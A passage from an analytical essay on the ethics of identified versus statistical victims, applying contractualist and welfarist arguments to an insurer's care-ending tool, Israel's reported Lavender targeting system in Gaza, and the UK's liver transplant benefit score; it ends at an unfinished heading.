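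The company cannot know that two people will die. If the risks are independent, there is about a 14 per cent chance that none of the 1,000 would die, a 27 per cent chance that exactly one would, and a 59 per cent chance that two or more would. If an ex post contractualist ignores these probabilities, even a one-in-a-billion risk is a problem, since it might kill somebody, whose complaint would then be as strong as the trapped miner's. Żuradzki points out that such a view would also forbid vaccinating babies against serious but non-fatal diseases, since a few may die from side effects.

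Aaron James's *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents this as a dilemma. Ex post complaints would rule out most public policy, while purely ex ante ones seem to lead back to the cost-benefit analysis that contractualists hoped to avoid. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, doubts that they can avoid it, because decisions about risk require trading some people's interests against others'. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, looks for a compromise that counts both the harm people suffer and the risks they live with.

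Frick doesn't think ex ante complaints settle every case. If they did, the company would have to rescue the one miner even if the repair would protect a million others and save 2,000 lives on average. He accepts that saving many more lives can outweigh the miner's complaint. Stefánsson, in *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, objects that Frick gives no principled way to decide how many more. So in the mine case, Frick's argument gives a reason for the rescue but doesn't settle whether saving one additional life outweighs that reason.

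#### Chance and ignorance

Ex ante complaints also depend on what the decision-maker knows, which can produce strange results. Żuradzki imagines that the riskier vaccine fails only in children with a rare gene, about 1,000 in a million. These children would die if given that vaccine, whether or not doctors know who they are. If doctors do know, each of these children faces certain death and has a decisive complaint, so the doctors should use the vaccine that paralyses a leg. If nobody has tested for the gene, each child seems to face a risk of only 0.1 per cent, and the doctors may use the riskier vaccine.

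Frick answers that doctors must use a test that is simple and costless but need not use one that is extremely expensive. This stops them from deliberately ignoring information they could easily get, but most real tests fall between these extremes. Żuradzki finds it implausible that a cheaper test could turn a permissible policy into a wrongful one, or that a name or identity number could change a public official's duties.

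One solution is to distinguish chance from ignorance. Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, defends a contractualism that discounts complaints only for objective risk. Suppose that two of the 1,000 miners work under a cracked roof that will certainly fall on them, although no one has noticed the crack. Their objective risk is 100 per cent, so on this view each has as strong a complaint as the trapped miner. If the danger is instead a gas explosion that could kill any of the miners, depending on who happens to be nearby, each miner's complaint is only 0.2 per cent as strong.

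Illness often mixes the two. In the insurance case, one patient may die because she happens to trip on a loose rug. Another may have had an undetected weakness that made death nearly certain once his therapy stopped. The insurer might have assigned both the same risk based on its records, but on a view like Steuwer's, the second patient has a much stronger complaint.

### Concentrated risk

Another argument for the rescue appeals to fairness. The trapped miner bears his risk alone, whereas the repair removes a risk that 1,000 people share. Daniels (2012), in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, argues that how concentrated a risk is matters morally. Someone facing certain death is worse off than someone who will probably survive, and many people think the worst off have a special claim to help.

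Żuradzki replies that this argument sometimes favours people nobody can identify. Suppose five trapped miners will all die without help. The company can save Anthony for certain, or open a shaft that will save one of the other four, giving each a 25 per cent chance. If fairness requires spreading chances, the company should open the shaft, even though Anthony is the only one it could be sure of saving. The argument is therefore about how risk is distributed, and identification matters only because identified people are often in greater danger.

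Others doubt that a chance of survival is worth anything in itself. The philosopher Caspar Hare remarks that if he dies, he is not significantly better off for having had a high chance of living. On this view, miners who die gain nothing from having been given a chance.

In later work, which Stefánsson quotes, Daniels thinks that concentration may break ties but not do more. It would give him a reason to choose the rescue if the repair saved one life on average, but the repair saves two. Daniels also holds that reasonable people can disagree about how much priority identified victims should get. He has long argued that when people disagree reasonably about rationing, they need a fair and public procedure to settle it. A mining company or an insurer that decides in secret therefore can't defend its decision by saying that reasonable people disagree.

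### The value of a chance

Stefánsson proposes that survival chances have decreasing marginal moral value, which gives concentrated risk more weight. On this view, raising someone's chance of survival from 0 to 10 per cent usually does more moral good than raising it from 80 to 90 per cent, just as an extra $100 is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one.

He illustrates this with the square root. If a person's chance of survival is p, its moral value is √p, and he adds these values across people. When two patients need the same kidney, giving it to one outright has a value of √1 + √0, or 1. Tossing a coin gives each a chance of 0.5 and has a value of 2 × √0.5, or about 1.41. This matches the common view that a fair lottery is better than picking someone.

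In the mine, the rescue raises one person's chance from 0 to 1, for a gain of exactly 1. If the other miners face no other danger, the repair raises each of their chances from 0.998 to 1, and the total gain is:

1,000 × (√1 − √0.998) ≈ 1.0005

The two projects are almost exactly tied, although one saves twice as many lives on average. When survival is already nearly certain, taking the square root gives a small gain in the chance of survival about half the value it would have if we simply counted lives, so two statistical lives are worth about one identified life.

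The result depends on the curve. With the fourth root instead of the square root, the repair is worth only about 0.5, and the rescue is clearly better. With a curve closer to a straight line, the repair is better. Stefánsson offers the square root only as an illustration, and his argument doesn't determine which curve is right. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to apply the argument, though he can fairly say that Frick and Daniels provide even less guidance.

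The value of the repair also depends on the other dangers the miners face. If the 1,000 miners each have only an 80 per cent chance of surviving the period, the repair raises it to 80.2 per cent and is worth about 1.12. If their chance is 50 per cent, the repair is worth about 1.41. Stefánsson therefore thinks that countries where most people face a high risk of death should give identified patients less priority than rich countries do. Similarly, frail patients' lost chances of survival count for more because their chances were lower to begin with.

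Stefánsson's view can also favour lotteries where most people would save the greater number. If one lifeboat holds four people and another holds one, and rescuers can reach only one boat, valuing chances by their square root favours a lottery that gives the single person about a 6 per cent chance of rescue. The rescuers might then let four people drown to save one. To reduce this risk, Stefánsson suggests that the marginal value of a chance may rise again close to certainty. But the repair raises the 1,000 miners' chances in that same range, from 99.8 to 100 per cent, so the change would favour the repair.

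### Counting lives equally

The simplest argument for the repair is that two lives are worth more than one. In a 2009 article on HIV in Africa, Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued that a limited budget should go to prevention if that would save more people than treating those already ill. They wrote that "statistical lives saved are just as real as identified lives saved". Frick countered that fairness gives people who are already ill a claim that can justify saving fewer lives.

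Brock later required any defence of the preference to explain why identified people should get priority without implying that their lives are worth more. An appeal to sympathy seems to fail this test, because some people attract a great deal of sympathy and others none. Stefánsson's view passes more easily, because it gives the same value to raising anyone's chance from 10 to 20 per cent. If a colleague changed places with the trapped miner, the colleague would get the priority instead.

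So equal worth alone does not settle the choice. Someone who thinks it requires saving the greater number also has to show that a person's chance of surviving doesn't matter apart from whether they live. Adler (2015), in *Welfarism, Equity, and the Choice Between Statistical and Identified Victims*, judges policies only by how well people's lives go, a view called welfarism. He scores each possible outcome by everyone's lifetime well-being, with extra weight for gains to people whose lives go badly, and then ranks policies by their average score.

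Suppose a miner who survives has a lifetime well-being of 80, and one who dies now has 40. With the extra weighting, moving someone from 40 to 80 is worth some amount W. The rescue saves one miner, so it is worth W, and the repair saves two on average, so it is worth 2W. This ratio holds whatever the weighting, because a miner who dies in a later accident ends up just as badly off as one who dies today.

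The trapped miner would get priority only if the weights applied to people's expected well-being, measured before anyone knows who will die. Stefánsson describes a problem for that approach, using two people and a coin toss:

| | Heads | Tails | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | Ann 39, Bob 60 | Ann 60, Bob 39 | 49.5 |
| Policy B | Ann 30, Bob 70 | Ann 70, Bob 30 | 50 |

Policy B gives both Ann and Bob slightly higher expected well-being, so a planner who looks only at expected well-being must choose it. But however the coin lands, Policy B leaves one of them much worse off than anyone would be under Policy A. A planner who cares most about the worst off would choose A after seeing either result, and it seems odd to choose differently only because the result isn't known yet.

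This is a good reason to give priority to people whose lives go badly, rather than to people whose prospects look bad at one moment. Stefánsson can avoid the problem because his weights apply to survival chances, not expected well-being. But he still has to claim that a chance is worth having even for someone who dies anyway, and Hare's remark makes that hard to accept.

Even some defenders of identified victims would choose the repair. Hare argues that, other things being equal, people should concentrate good effects and spread out bad ones. Saving one identified person does that person a lot of good, while slightly improving many people's chances does each of them only a little. This favours the identified person when one life is at stake on each side. But Hare also holds that people have a stronger obligation to aid two merely statistical people than to aid one identified person. Of the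 defences of the rescue, only Frick's ex ante complaints and a steep enough version of Stefánsson's curve can make one miner outweigh two, and both need further assumptions to do so.

### When the decision creates the risk

Nearly all of these arguments concern whom to aid. In the mine case, the danger already exists, and the company has to decide whom to protect. But an insurer that ends coverage its patients are entitled to creates a risk, or at least removes a protection they had paid for. A welfare department that bills people for debts they don't owe plainly creates a risk.

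People seem to accept harm more readily when they do not know who will suffer it, although Żuradzki notes that researchers have studied this less than they have studied giving. He cites an example from the philosopher John Broome. Many people will accept a large construction project, such as a bridge, that will probably kill a worker, but they would object much more strongly if they knew in advance which worker. Broome found the acceptance suspicious because the two cases differ only in what people know.

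Suppose that no one is trapped underground, and the mining company removes some roof supports and sells the timber, adding a 0.2 per cent risk of death for each of 1,000 miners. The arguments for the rescue were reasons why the needs of someone in greater danger might come before those of the 1,000. Here no one is in greater danger, and the miners' safety is weighed only against money. The company's act is also wrong under ex ante contractualism, as long as the proceeds bring each shareholder only a few dollars, because a 0.2 per cent risk of death is a far greater burden than losing a few dollars.

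In a harder variant, the company sells the timber to pay for the rescue. If we compare only the sizes of ex ante complaints, the trapped miner still has the strongest one, because the miner faces certain death while each of the others faces a small new risk. But the company would be endangering 1,000 people who were safe, and would on average kill two of them to save one. Most people would find this much harder to justify than leaving an old hazard unrepaired. A contractualist can agree, but since the risk is 0.2 per cent in both cases, they must add a separate reason why creating a risk is worse than failing to remove one.

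Spreading a risk does sometimes make a harmful decision easier to justify. Stefánsson imagines two vaccines that would each eliminate a fatal childhood disease but kill one child. The first would kill a particular child with a known rare mutation, and the second would kill a child determined by chance. He thinks the second is better, and worth paying more for. This seems right, because every parent could accept a tiny risk in return for protection against a deadly disease, but nobody could offer that reason to the child with the mutation. The justification depends on the children who bear the risk also getting the protection.

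An insurer might try a similar argument. Suppose it saves $50 million by ending rehabilitation early and passes this on to its 10 million members, at $5 each. For a patient already in a nursing facility, taking on a 0.2 per cent risk of death for $5 is a terrible bargain. But at the start of the year, when nobody knows who will need rehabilitation, each member has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being among the 10,000 patients affected. Each member's added risk of death is then two in a million, which someone might accept for a lower premium.

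Ex ante complaints therefore become weaker the earlier we assess them, and the insurer clearly benefits from choosing an early moment. It would at least have to tell members what they were giving up before they enrolled to justify that choice. A patient whose policy promised the care can reasonably object when she is in the nursing facility and the insurer breaks that promise.

Even from the earlier standpoint, the saving is too small to justify the risk. The insurer saves only $2.5 million for each extra death, while US regulators typically value a statistical life at more than $10 million. At $10 million per life, avoiding a two-in-a-million risk of death is worth $20 per person, four times the saving. The result might differ for very frail patients with little time left if regulators valued years of life instead of lives. But Schelling's method was meant to take statistical deaths seriously,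 and an insurer that applied it honestly would often find that the deaths outweighed the savings.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises another problem for ex ante contractualism, arguing that it cannot account for the compensation that victims of useful but risky activities ought to receive. If a patient can complain only about a small risk, and the insurer could justify that risk, then no complaint remains when the patient dies. That is hard to believe, because a driver may be entitled to use the road and still owe something to a pedestrian injured without any fault on either side.

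*Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John, 2014) concludes that ex ante contractualism identifies important considerations but may not be a complete ethics of risk. The most important consideration for allocation is that people can sometimes justify a policy to everyone it endangers, even when they know it will kill some of them. The policy has to offer those at risk enough in return, and its administrators must not keep each person's estimated risk low by refusing to find out who is in danger. A benefits agency that stops payments in error meets neither condition if the claimants gain nothing and the agency never checks which of them depend on the money.

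Stefánsson's square root gives a rough upper limit on how much the statistical character of the deaths could excuse, if patients scored by software are statistical victims. In the insurance case, the chance of surviving the year falls from 90 to 89.8 per cent for each of 10,000 patients. The total loss of value is 10,000 × (√0.9 − √0.898), or about 10.5. Killing 20 people who would otherwise certainly have lived would mean a loss of 20. Even on a view that favours identified victims, the insurer's decision would be a little over half as bad as deliberately picking out 20 people to die, leaving aside what it had promised its patients.

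## Are the victims of allocation statistical and the victims of targeting identified?

Any discount for statistical deaths helps the insurer only if its patients are statistical victims. Judging by the records in the two invented cases, the insurer's patients seem to be identified and the armed force's victims statistical, which is the opposite of what one might assume. The insurer has a file on each of its 10,000 patients, with a name, a date of birth and a predicted length of stay. The armed force does not know who its 20 victims are until somebody examines the bodies.

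The question is confusing because "identified" can mean at least four things, any of which can be true without the others. It can mean that the decision-maker knows the victim's name, has assessed the victim individually, or knows how much danger the decision puts that particular person in. It can also mean that someone can tell afterwards that the decision killed the victim.

| | Name known | Individually assessed | Own risk known beforehand | Death traceable afterwards |
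|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance tool | Yes | Yes, by a predicted stay | Rarely | Rarely |
| Transplant list | Yes | Yes, by a score | Roughly | Sometimes |
| Autonomous weapon attacking a sensor profile | No | Only as a match | Not until it finds a match | Yes |
| Strike on a named person | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |

An allocation system usually has a named file and a personal score for everyone it refuses. But an insurer's tool may predict only how long a patient will need care, which is a poor guide to how likely she is to die if the care stops early. If she dies, her death is statistical in the sense that whether the insurer caused it is a matter of probability.

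Patients waiting for a liver are identified more fully. A MELD score estimates how likely someone is to die within about three months without a transplant, so doctors know roughly how much danger a patient is in when they offer a liver to somebody else. If he dies of liver failure the following week, they also know that he needed a transplant. It is harder to know whether he would have lived under a different ranking rule, because that rule might have sent the liver to a third patient.

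An autonomous weapon can kill people whom no one has named or studied. It checks only whether they match its target profile, yet each death can clearly be attributed to it. The usual picture of targeting, in which the victim is identified beforehand, fits only strikes on named people, and even then it leaves out bystanders.

### Lavender

Targeting can become statistical even when every target has a name, as the Israeli military's use of a database called Lavender shows. Israel previously allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found the target to be a senior Hamas operative, according to Fortune (2024). That changed after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023.

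In *‘Lavender’*, Yuval Abraham (2024) reported that, according to six Israeli intelligence officers, the Lavender system rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and marked up to 37,000 of them as suspected militants. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. The military often attacked these men at home at night, with their families present.

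The officers also knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 of the people on it had only a loose connection to a militant group, or none. Each of them was identified individually, but the errors were known only statistically, because nobody could tell these 3,700 people from the other 33,300.

An officer approving one strike sees a man who is probably a fighter, while a general approving the use of the list knows it contains thousands of errors. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) argues that judging attacks one at a time, as the laws of war require, reveals almost nothing about the overall result when an army generates targets by the thousand. This is a little too strong, because a careful review of each case would catch some mistakes, though a 20-second check would catch very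 few.

Bystanders were more literally statistical. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. Senior commanders also approved a few attacks on Hamas leaders that they knew would each endanger more than 100 civilians.

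Officers often estimated the number of bystanders with a crude model. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels to estimate what share of the residents remained. Officers then assumed the same share had stayed in the target's building. Suppose 60 people lived there before the war and phone use in the sector has fallen by three-quarters. The estimate would then be 15 people, below the limit of 20. But there could be 50 people inside if relatives from other districts have moved in. Phone use is also a poor guide to how many people remain if the power is out.

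After a strike, the dead are particular people rather than an estimated number. On 10 October 2023 the air force bombed a house to kill Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad. According to his brother, the bomb also killed 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old boy named Zein.

#### Denials and later evidence

The Israeli military rejects much of this account. In 2024 it told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denied using artificial intelligence to predict whether someone was a terrorist, and said its procedures required an individual assessment of every target.

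The dispute revived in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary directed by Abraham and Rachel Szor. Its title is Hebrew military shorthand for collateral damage. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) counts 24 anonymous military and intelligence witnesses. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*, they describe how the army sets a number of acceptable civilian deaths for each potential strike, with a baby and an adult each counting as one.

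The IDF replied that nobody could verify who these witnesses were. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reproduces a longer rebuttal, in which the IDF said that artificial intelligence had never independently selected a target. It also denied that its directives had ever automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk.

Some points have become clearer since 2024. Both sides accept that Lavender exists and that intelligence analysts use it. The limit of 20 is well supported because The Times checked the orders with officers who knew their content, and the military acknowledged changing its rules of engagement. The limit is compatible with the later denial, since an officer who may risk up to 20 lives still has to judge whether the target justifies the risk. In November 2023 the military halved the limit for low-ranking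 militants who posed no imminent threat.

Officers seem to have relied on Lavender to varying degrees. Three officers told The Times that some units treated a listing as enough to confirm that someone was a militant. Other officers confirmed a target only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. The military says that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

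The figures of 37,000 people and a 10 per cent error rate still depend on Abraham's sources. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which makes a substantial error rate plausible but does not confirm the 10 per cent figure. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems.

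In 2025 journalists obtained figures from an Israeli military intelligence database of 47,653 named operatives. According to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, the database listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead by May of that year, when Gaza's Health Ministry had counted 53,000 deaths. This method counts as civilians all the dead whom the army had not listed as fighters, which is about 44,100 people, or 83 per cent. The army confirmed that the database exists but rejected the figures. The percentage would be too high if many dead fighters were never identified by name, and too low if the ministry missed many civilian deaths.

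When a patient dies after losing cover, her family can look up what her policy entitled her to but will struggle to prove that the insurer caused her death. A family in Gaza has the opposite difficulty, because they know that a bomb killed their son but may find it very hard to prove that he was not a fighter.

### What information changes

Hardly anyone would excuse a commander who argued, like the insurer, that the weapon endangered no one in particular. Suppose 10,000 people live in the area where the weapon operates, and the commander knows only that about 20 of them will match its profile. As far as the commander can tell, each resident has a 0.2 per cent risk of being killed, the same as the added risk for each of the insurer's patients. But the figure is low only because the commander does not know which residents match the profile. Once the weapon is released, those who match will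 almost certainly die, and the rest are nearly safe.

Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. identified lives in benefit-cost analysis*, base the distinction between statistical and identified lives on what people know about how risk differs between individuals. Such differences nearly always exist, so identification is a matter of degree. A life can become more identified as people learn more about these differences, without any change in who is in danger.

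Their main concern is how such information affects benefit-cost analysis, which compares a project's benefits with the money people would need in return for its risks. A simplified example shows the effect. Two people each have $100,000 and a 90 per cent chance of surviving the year, and money is worth nothing to them if they die. A project would lower each person's chance to 60 per cent. Each would need $50,000 to be no worse off, because:

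0.6 × $150,000 = 0.9 × $100,000

The total compensation is $100,000. Suppose a test then shows that the project would lower one person's chance of survival to 30 per cent and leave the other's unchanged. The first person needs $200,000, because 0.3 × $300,000 is also $90,000, and the second needs nothing. The expected number of deaths is the same, but the compensation has doubled, so a project worth $150,000 would pass before the test and fail after it.

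Each further increase in the risk of death takes more money to offset, because money is of little use to someone who will probably be dead. No sum can compensate a person who is certain to die. Broome's construction project could therefore look acceptable today and infinitely bad tomorrow, when we learn which worker will die.

However, benefit-cost analysis does not always favour identified lives. In the same example, the two people would together pay about $67,000 to stop the project, both before and after the test. Hammitt and Treich find that the effect also depends on whether the information is about the danger people already face or the danger the project adds.

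### Duties to the people a prediction picks out

Suppose the insurer buys a better model and learns that 9,900 of its 10,000 patients can safely go home. For the other 100, going home raises the chance of dying within a year from 10 to 30 per cent. The expected number of extra deaths is still 20, but the insurer can now prevent them by continuing cover for just those 100 patients. At $5,000 a stay, that costs $500,000, or $25,000 for each life saved, compared with $2.5 million for each life saved if it covered everyone.

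Prediction can therefore create a new duty even if identified lives count for no more than statistical ones, because preventing the deaths then takes far fewer resources. Anyone who accepts ex ante complaints has a further reason to recognise the duty, since each of the 100 can now object to an added risk of 20 percentage points instead of 0.2.

However, the model has to predict whose risk of death changes when care ends. Knowing which patients are most likely to die is not enough, because some of them will die with or without rehabilitation. The effect of ending care is harder to learn, because no patient both keeps and loses cover. If the model is wrong, the insurer may send home someone who needed to stay.

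Better prediction also makes deaths easier to trace to the insurer's decision. If the insurer ends cover for the 100 anyway, about 30 of them will die, 20 because of the decision. The chance that the decision caused any given death is then about 67 per cent in this group, compared with 2 per cent among all 10,000. A 67 per cent chance would meet the usual standard of proof in a civil court, so the insurer has a financial reason not to make the prediction.

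### Choosing not to look

An insurer that declines to buy the model in the hope of keeping its patients statistical still has a duty to protect the 100 who are in danger. Frick's view that decision-makers must use cheap tests but not extremely expensive ones leaves most cases open, but arithmetic helps here. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the insurer should spend the $50 million needed to keep covering all 10,000 patients for as long as it cannot tell who is in danger. With the model, it could protect the 100 for $500,000, so the model is worth buying at any price below $49.5 million.

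Insurers may also already have much of the relevant information. UnitedHealth says nH Predict estimates patients' recovery and their risk of returning to hospital. These estimates do not show how ending care would affect a patient, but a company that studies patients' records to predict when care will end cannot easily claim that checking the same records for signs of danger is too much trouble.

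Some ignorance is defensible. People may reasonably want to keep their genetic information from insurers, who might use it to avoid covering them. Hammitt and Treich point out that information can even reduce social welfare when officials rely on benefit-cost analysis. If the $150,000 project gives each person $75,000, their combined expected welfare rises from 180,000 to 210,000 on this simple measure. The gain is the same whether or not anyone runs the test, but officials who ran it would reject the project.

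This is a poor argument for keeping the endangered person ignorant. Her expected welfare falls from 90,000 to 52,500, and all the gain goes to the other person. Ignorance is much easier to defend when it protects the people at risk, as with genetic information, than when it protects the operator or makes a project easier to approve.

Broome's example also suggests a subtler way to avoid learning who is at risk, which is to decide before the information arrives. An insurer that ends cover on Monday because the risk scores are due on Tuesday is no better than one that receives the scores and deletes them. Insurers seldom have a good reason not to wait, unlike a doctor with one ventilator and two patients who cannot breathe.

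Armies face the same choice about bystanders. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* objects that calculating collateral damage is not, by itself, evidence of targeting civilians. That is right, and an army that made no estimate would behave worse. It is harder to say how much effort officers should put into getting the estimate right.

Better methods were available in Gaza. According to Kingsley, officers sometimes hacked a target's phone to hear who was with him, or tried to trace the phones of the building's other residents, which could take more than an hour. Early in the war, they often lacked the time to do this for low-ranking militants. In one attack in November 2023, nobody had checked the target's location for seven hours before the strike. He had already left, and the strike killed two women. Starting that month, American officers repeatedly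 warned that the phone-based model was dangerously inaccurate, and Israeli air force analysts urged their colleagues to use more drone surveillance.

Lack of time is a better excuse when the target is about to fire a rocket than when he is a junior militant asleep at home, because in the second case the army itself set the pace of the bombing. Israeli commanders believed after 7 October that the country's existence was at stake, which may justify some haste in the first days. But 11 officers told The Times that even reviews held after strikes rarely tried to count the dead civilians, so officers had almost no way to learn how wrong their estimates were. The commanders' belief would not explain that omission. The military says it does assess the aftermath of its strikes and has reviewed hundreds of incidents.

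## If a system saves lives overall, do the people it leaves to die have a complaint?

The insurer in the invented case saves money but would struggle to show that its policy saves lives. People who run a transplant list have a better defence, because they can argue that more patients would die under a different rule. There are never enough livers, so some patients will die under any rule. The UK's rule for sharing out livers is a good test of this defence because the transplant service publishes its results and critics have studied the rule closely.

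### How the liver score works

Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, has offered most livers from brain-dead donors to named adults on a single national list. Before that, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients according to need. According to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the change was meant to gain more years of life from transplanted livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list. NHS Blood and Transplant reported that 781 people were waiting at the end of March 2025.

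NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the steps. A few groups come first, such as people whose livers have suddenly failed. If none of them takes the liver, software calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each suitable patient on the main list. It uses 16 facts about the patient, including age and several blood tests, and six about the donor, so a patient's score changes with each liver. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and the hospital has 45 minutes to respond. The formula is:

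score = predicted survival with this liver − predicted survival without a transplant

Both predictions stop at five years, so a patient who would live another 40 years with the liver is counted as living only five. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, say the limit exists because the designers had good records only for the first five years after a transplant.

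The limit matters most for young patients. Researchers modelled the scores of 1,808 people who had attended the liver transplant unit in Edinburgh, supplementing their records with synthetic data. By the usual measures of liver disease, patients aged 60 and over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49, but the median predictions gave the two groups very different gains:

60 and over: 1,599 − 263 = 1,336 days

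25 to 49: 1,573 − 861 = 712 days

Older patients therefore score nearly twice as high, with a median of 1,317 compared with 706 for younger patients. (Subtracting one median survival prediction from the other only approximates these scores.) The two groups' predicted survival with a transplant differs by just 26 days, so nearly all of the gap in scores comes from the prediction that younger patients would live longer without one.

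That prediction may well be right in general, but the records could exaggerate it. Doctors used to give livers to their sickest patients, so the records may include few very sick young people who went without a transplant. Even if the prediction is right, the score leaves out most of what a young patient stands to gain. Suppose a 30-year-old would live four years without a transplant and 40 with one. She would gain 36 years, but the score can count at most one of them.

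### The patients who lost priority

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, discovered by accident that a score would decide whether she got a liver. Narayanan and colleagues recount that her doctors knew little about the score and could not override it, and that there was no way to appeal. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times in 2023 that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

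The transplant service replied that over three years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score, and another 285 through other routes. The first figure shows that Trivedi's claim was too strong, but about two-thirds of these young recipients got their livers without the score's help. Some of the other routes use livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, which a hospital can give to any patient on its own list. According to the service's own policy, these livers are about twice as likely to fail.

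In 2023 agediscrimination.info reported that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. Any rule that puts the people in most danger first makes others wait, so a longer wait isn't unfair in itself. But the difference is harder to defend if the younger patients are just as ill, as they were in Edinburgh. In the modelling, some older patients scored high enough to expect an offer before they were sick enough to join the list, while many younger patients had to become critically ill first.

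The score also went wrong for people with liver cancer. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) added cancer to the records of simulated patients with chronic liver disease. This should have worsened their outlook, but the score's model predicted that they would live longer without a transplant, about twice as long if the tumour was small. That lowered their scores and their chance of being offered a liver. During the scheme's first three years, real cancer patients rarely got livers through the score. They were 58 per cent more likely than patients with liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or become too ill for a transplant.

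This probably happened because the designers fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer. If the cancer patients in the records had healthier livers than the others, adding a tumour to someone's file moved them into a group with better prospects. Nobody could see this from either model alone. The service's advisers agreed in November 2019 to review access for cancer patients, according to a paper from NHS Blood and Transplant, but the service did not update the score until October 2022.

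### Did the scheme save lives?

The service's main defence is that fewer people died. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) reports that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years and that survival after a transplant got no worse. Death rates on the list also became about equal across age groups, as more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones. This suggests that older patients had been dying more often than younger ones under the old rules, and so had a complaint too.

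Later results are less clear. Before the scheme began, 10 to 11 per cent of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, completed in October 2025. In the years since, the share has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. Within two years of joining, it was 12 to 14 per cent before the scheme and 9 to 14 per cent afterwards.

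About 960 adults join the list each year. A fall from 10.5 to 6 per cent would mean about 43 fewer people dying or becoming too ill, and a rise to 12 per cent would mean about 14 more. The pandemic caused some of the disruption because several transplant centres closed for a time. Survival in the first year after a transplant did not change significantly.

The score may have contributed little even to the early gains, because the UK introduced it at the same time as the national list. A much simpler formula might have saved as many lives by moving livers to the regions with the sickest patients. The designers did simulate scores based only on need or only on survival after a transplant, and found that the combined score did best. But the simulations depended on predictions of who would have died, and those predictions were implausible for cancer patients.

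The scheme may soon change. A formal review in 2025 recommended a simpler score based on need, according to *NLOS*, a response from the charity PSC Support. The charity supports people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease usually diagnosed in a patient's twenties or thirties. The review's draft also called for an appeals process, a calculator that would let patients see their own priority, and an end to using age without adjustment. The charity was less pleased that some changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened. In November 2025, statisticians were still working out what the recommendations would do, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research*.

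### Lives or years of life

"Saving the most lives" can mean several things on a transplant list. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals that the service considered. A rule based on need gives the liver to whoever would die soonest without it, and a rule based on utility gives it to whoever would live longest with it. A rule based on benefit gives it to whoever's life it would extend the most. The invented patients below show how much the choice of rule and the five-year limit affect who gets the liver.

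| Patient | Survival without a transplant | Survival with one | Full gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, 58 | 2 months | 7 years | 82 months | 58 months |
| Karl, 63 | 10 months | 12 years | 134 months | 50 months |
| Leah, 28 | 3 years | 40 years | 444 months | 24 months |

Leah has the largest full gain and Ruth the smallest. With the five-year limit, the order reverses and matches the order of need. This will tend to happen whenever everyone is likely to live at least five years with a transplant, which is roughly what patients must show to join the list. Narayanan and colleagues likewise think the real score mostly measures need. That is awkward for the service, which adopted a benefit score to take account of what happens after the transplant.

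Urgency is a better defence of the limit than missing data. Without a transplant, Ruth will be dead in two months, while Leah has three years in which another liver may become available. As Leah gets sicker, her predicted survival without a transplant will shorten and her score will rise. A service whose main aim is to prevent deaths should treat Ruth first. Someone who thinks that a 58-year-old's life matters as much as a 28-year-old's may also be glad that the score ignores survival decades from now.

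But Leah can't safely wait indefinitely, because patients who get too sick can no longer survive the operation. Waiting is also a harm in itself. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, someone who had a transplant at 39 describes waiting more than three years and being too ill to work by the second. Another patient, who was 27 at transplant, had secretly planned suicide in case life on the list got any worse. The score counts days alive regardless of how bad they are.

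Leah could also appeal to what the health economist Alan Williams called the "fair innings" argument. Ruth has had 30 more years than Leah, and if only one of them can live, it seems fairer to save the person who has lived less. Adler's welfarism, which gives extra weight to people whose whole lives go badly, supports the same choice. Neither argument shows that a hospital should always prefer the young, but each gives Leah an objection that would remain even if the system reduced deaths this year.

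### Should the numbers decide?

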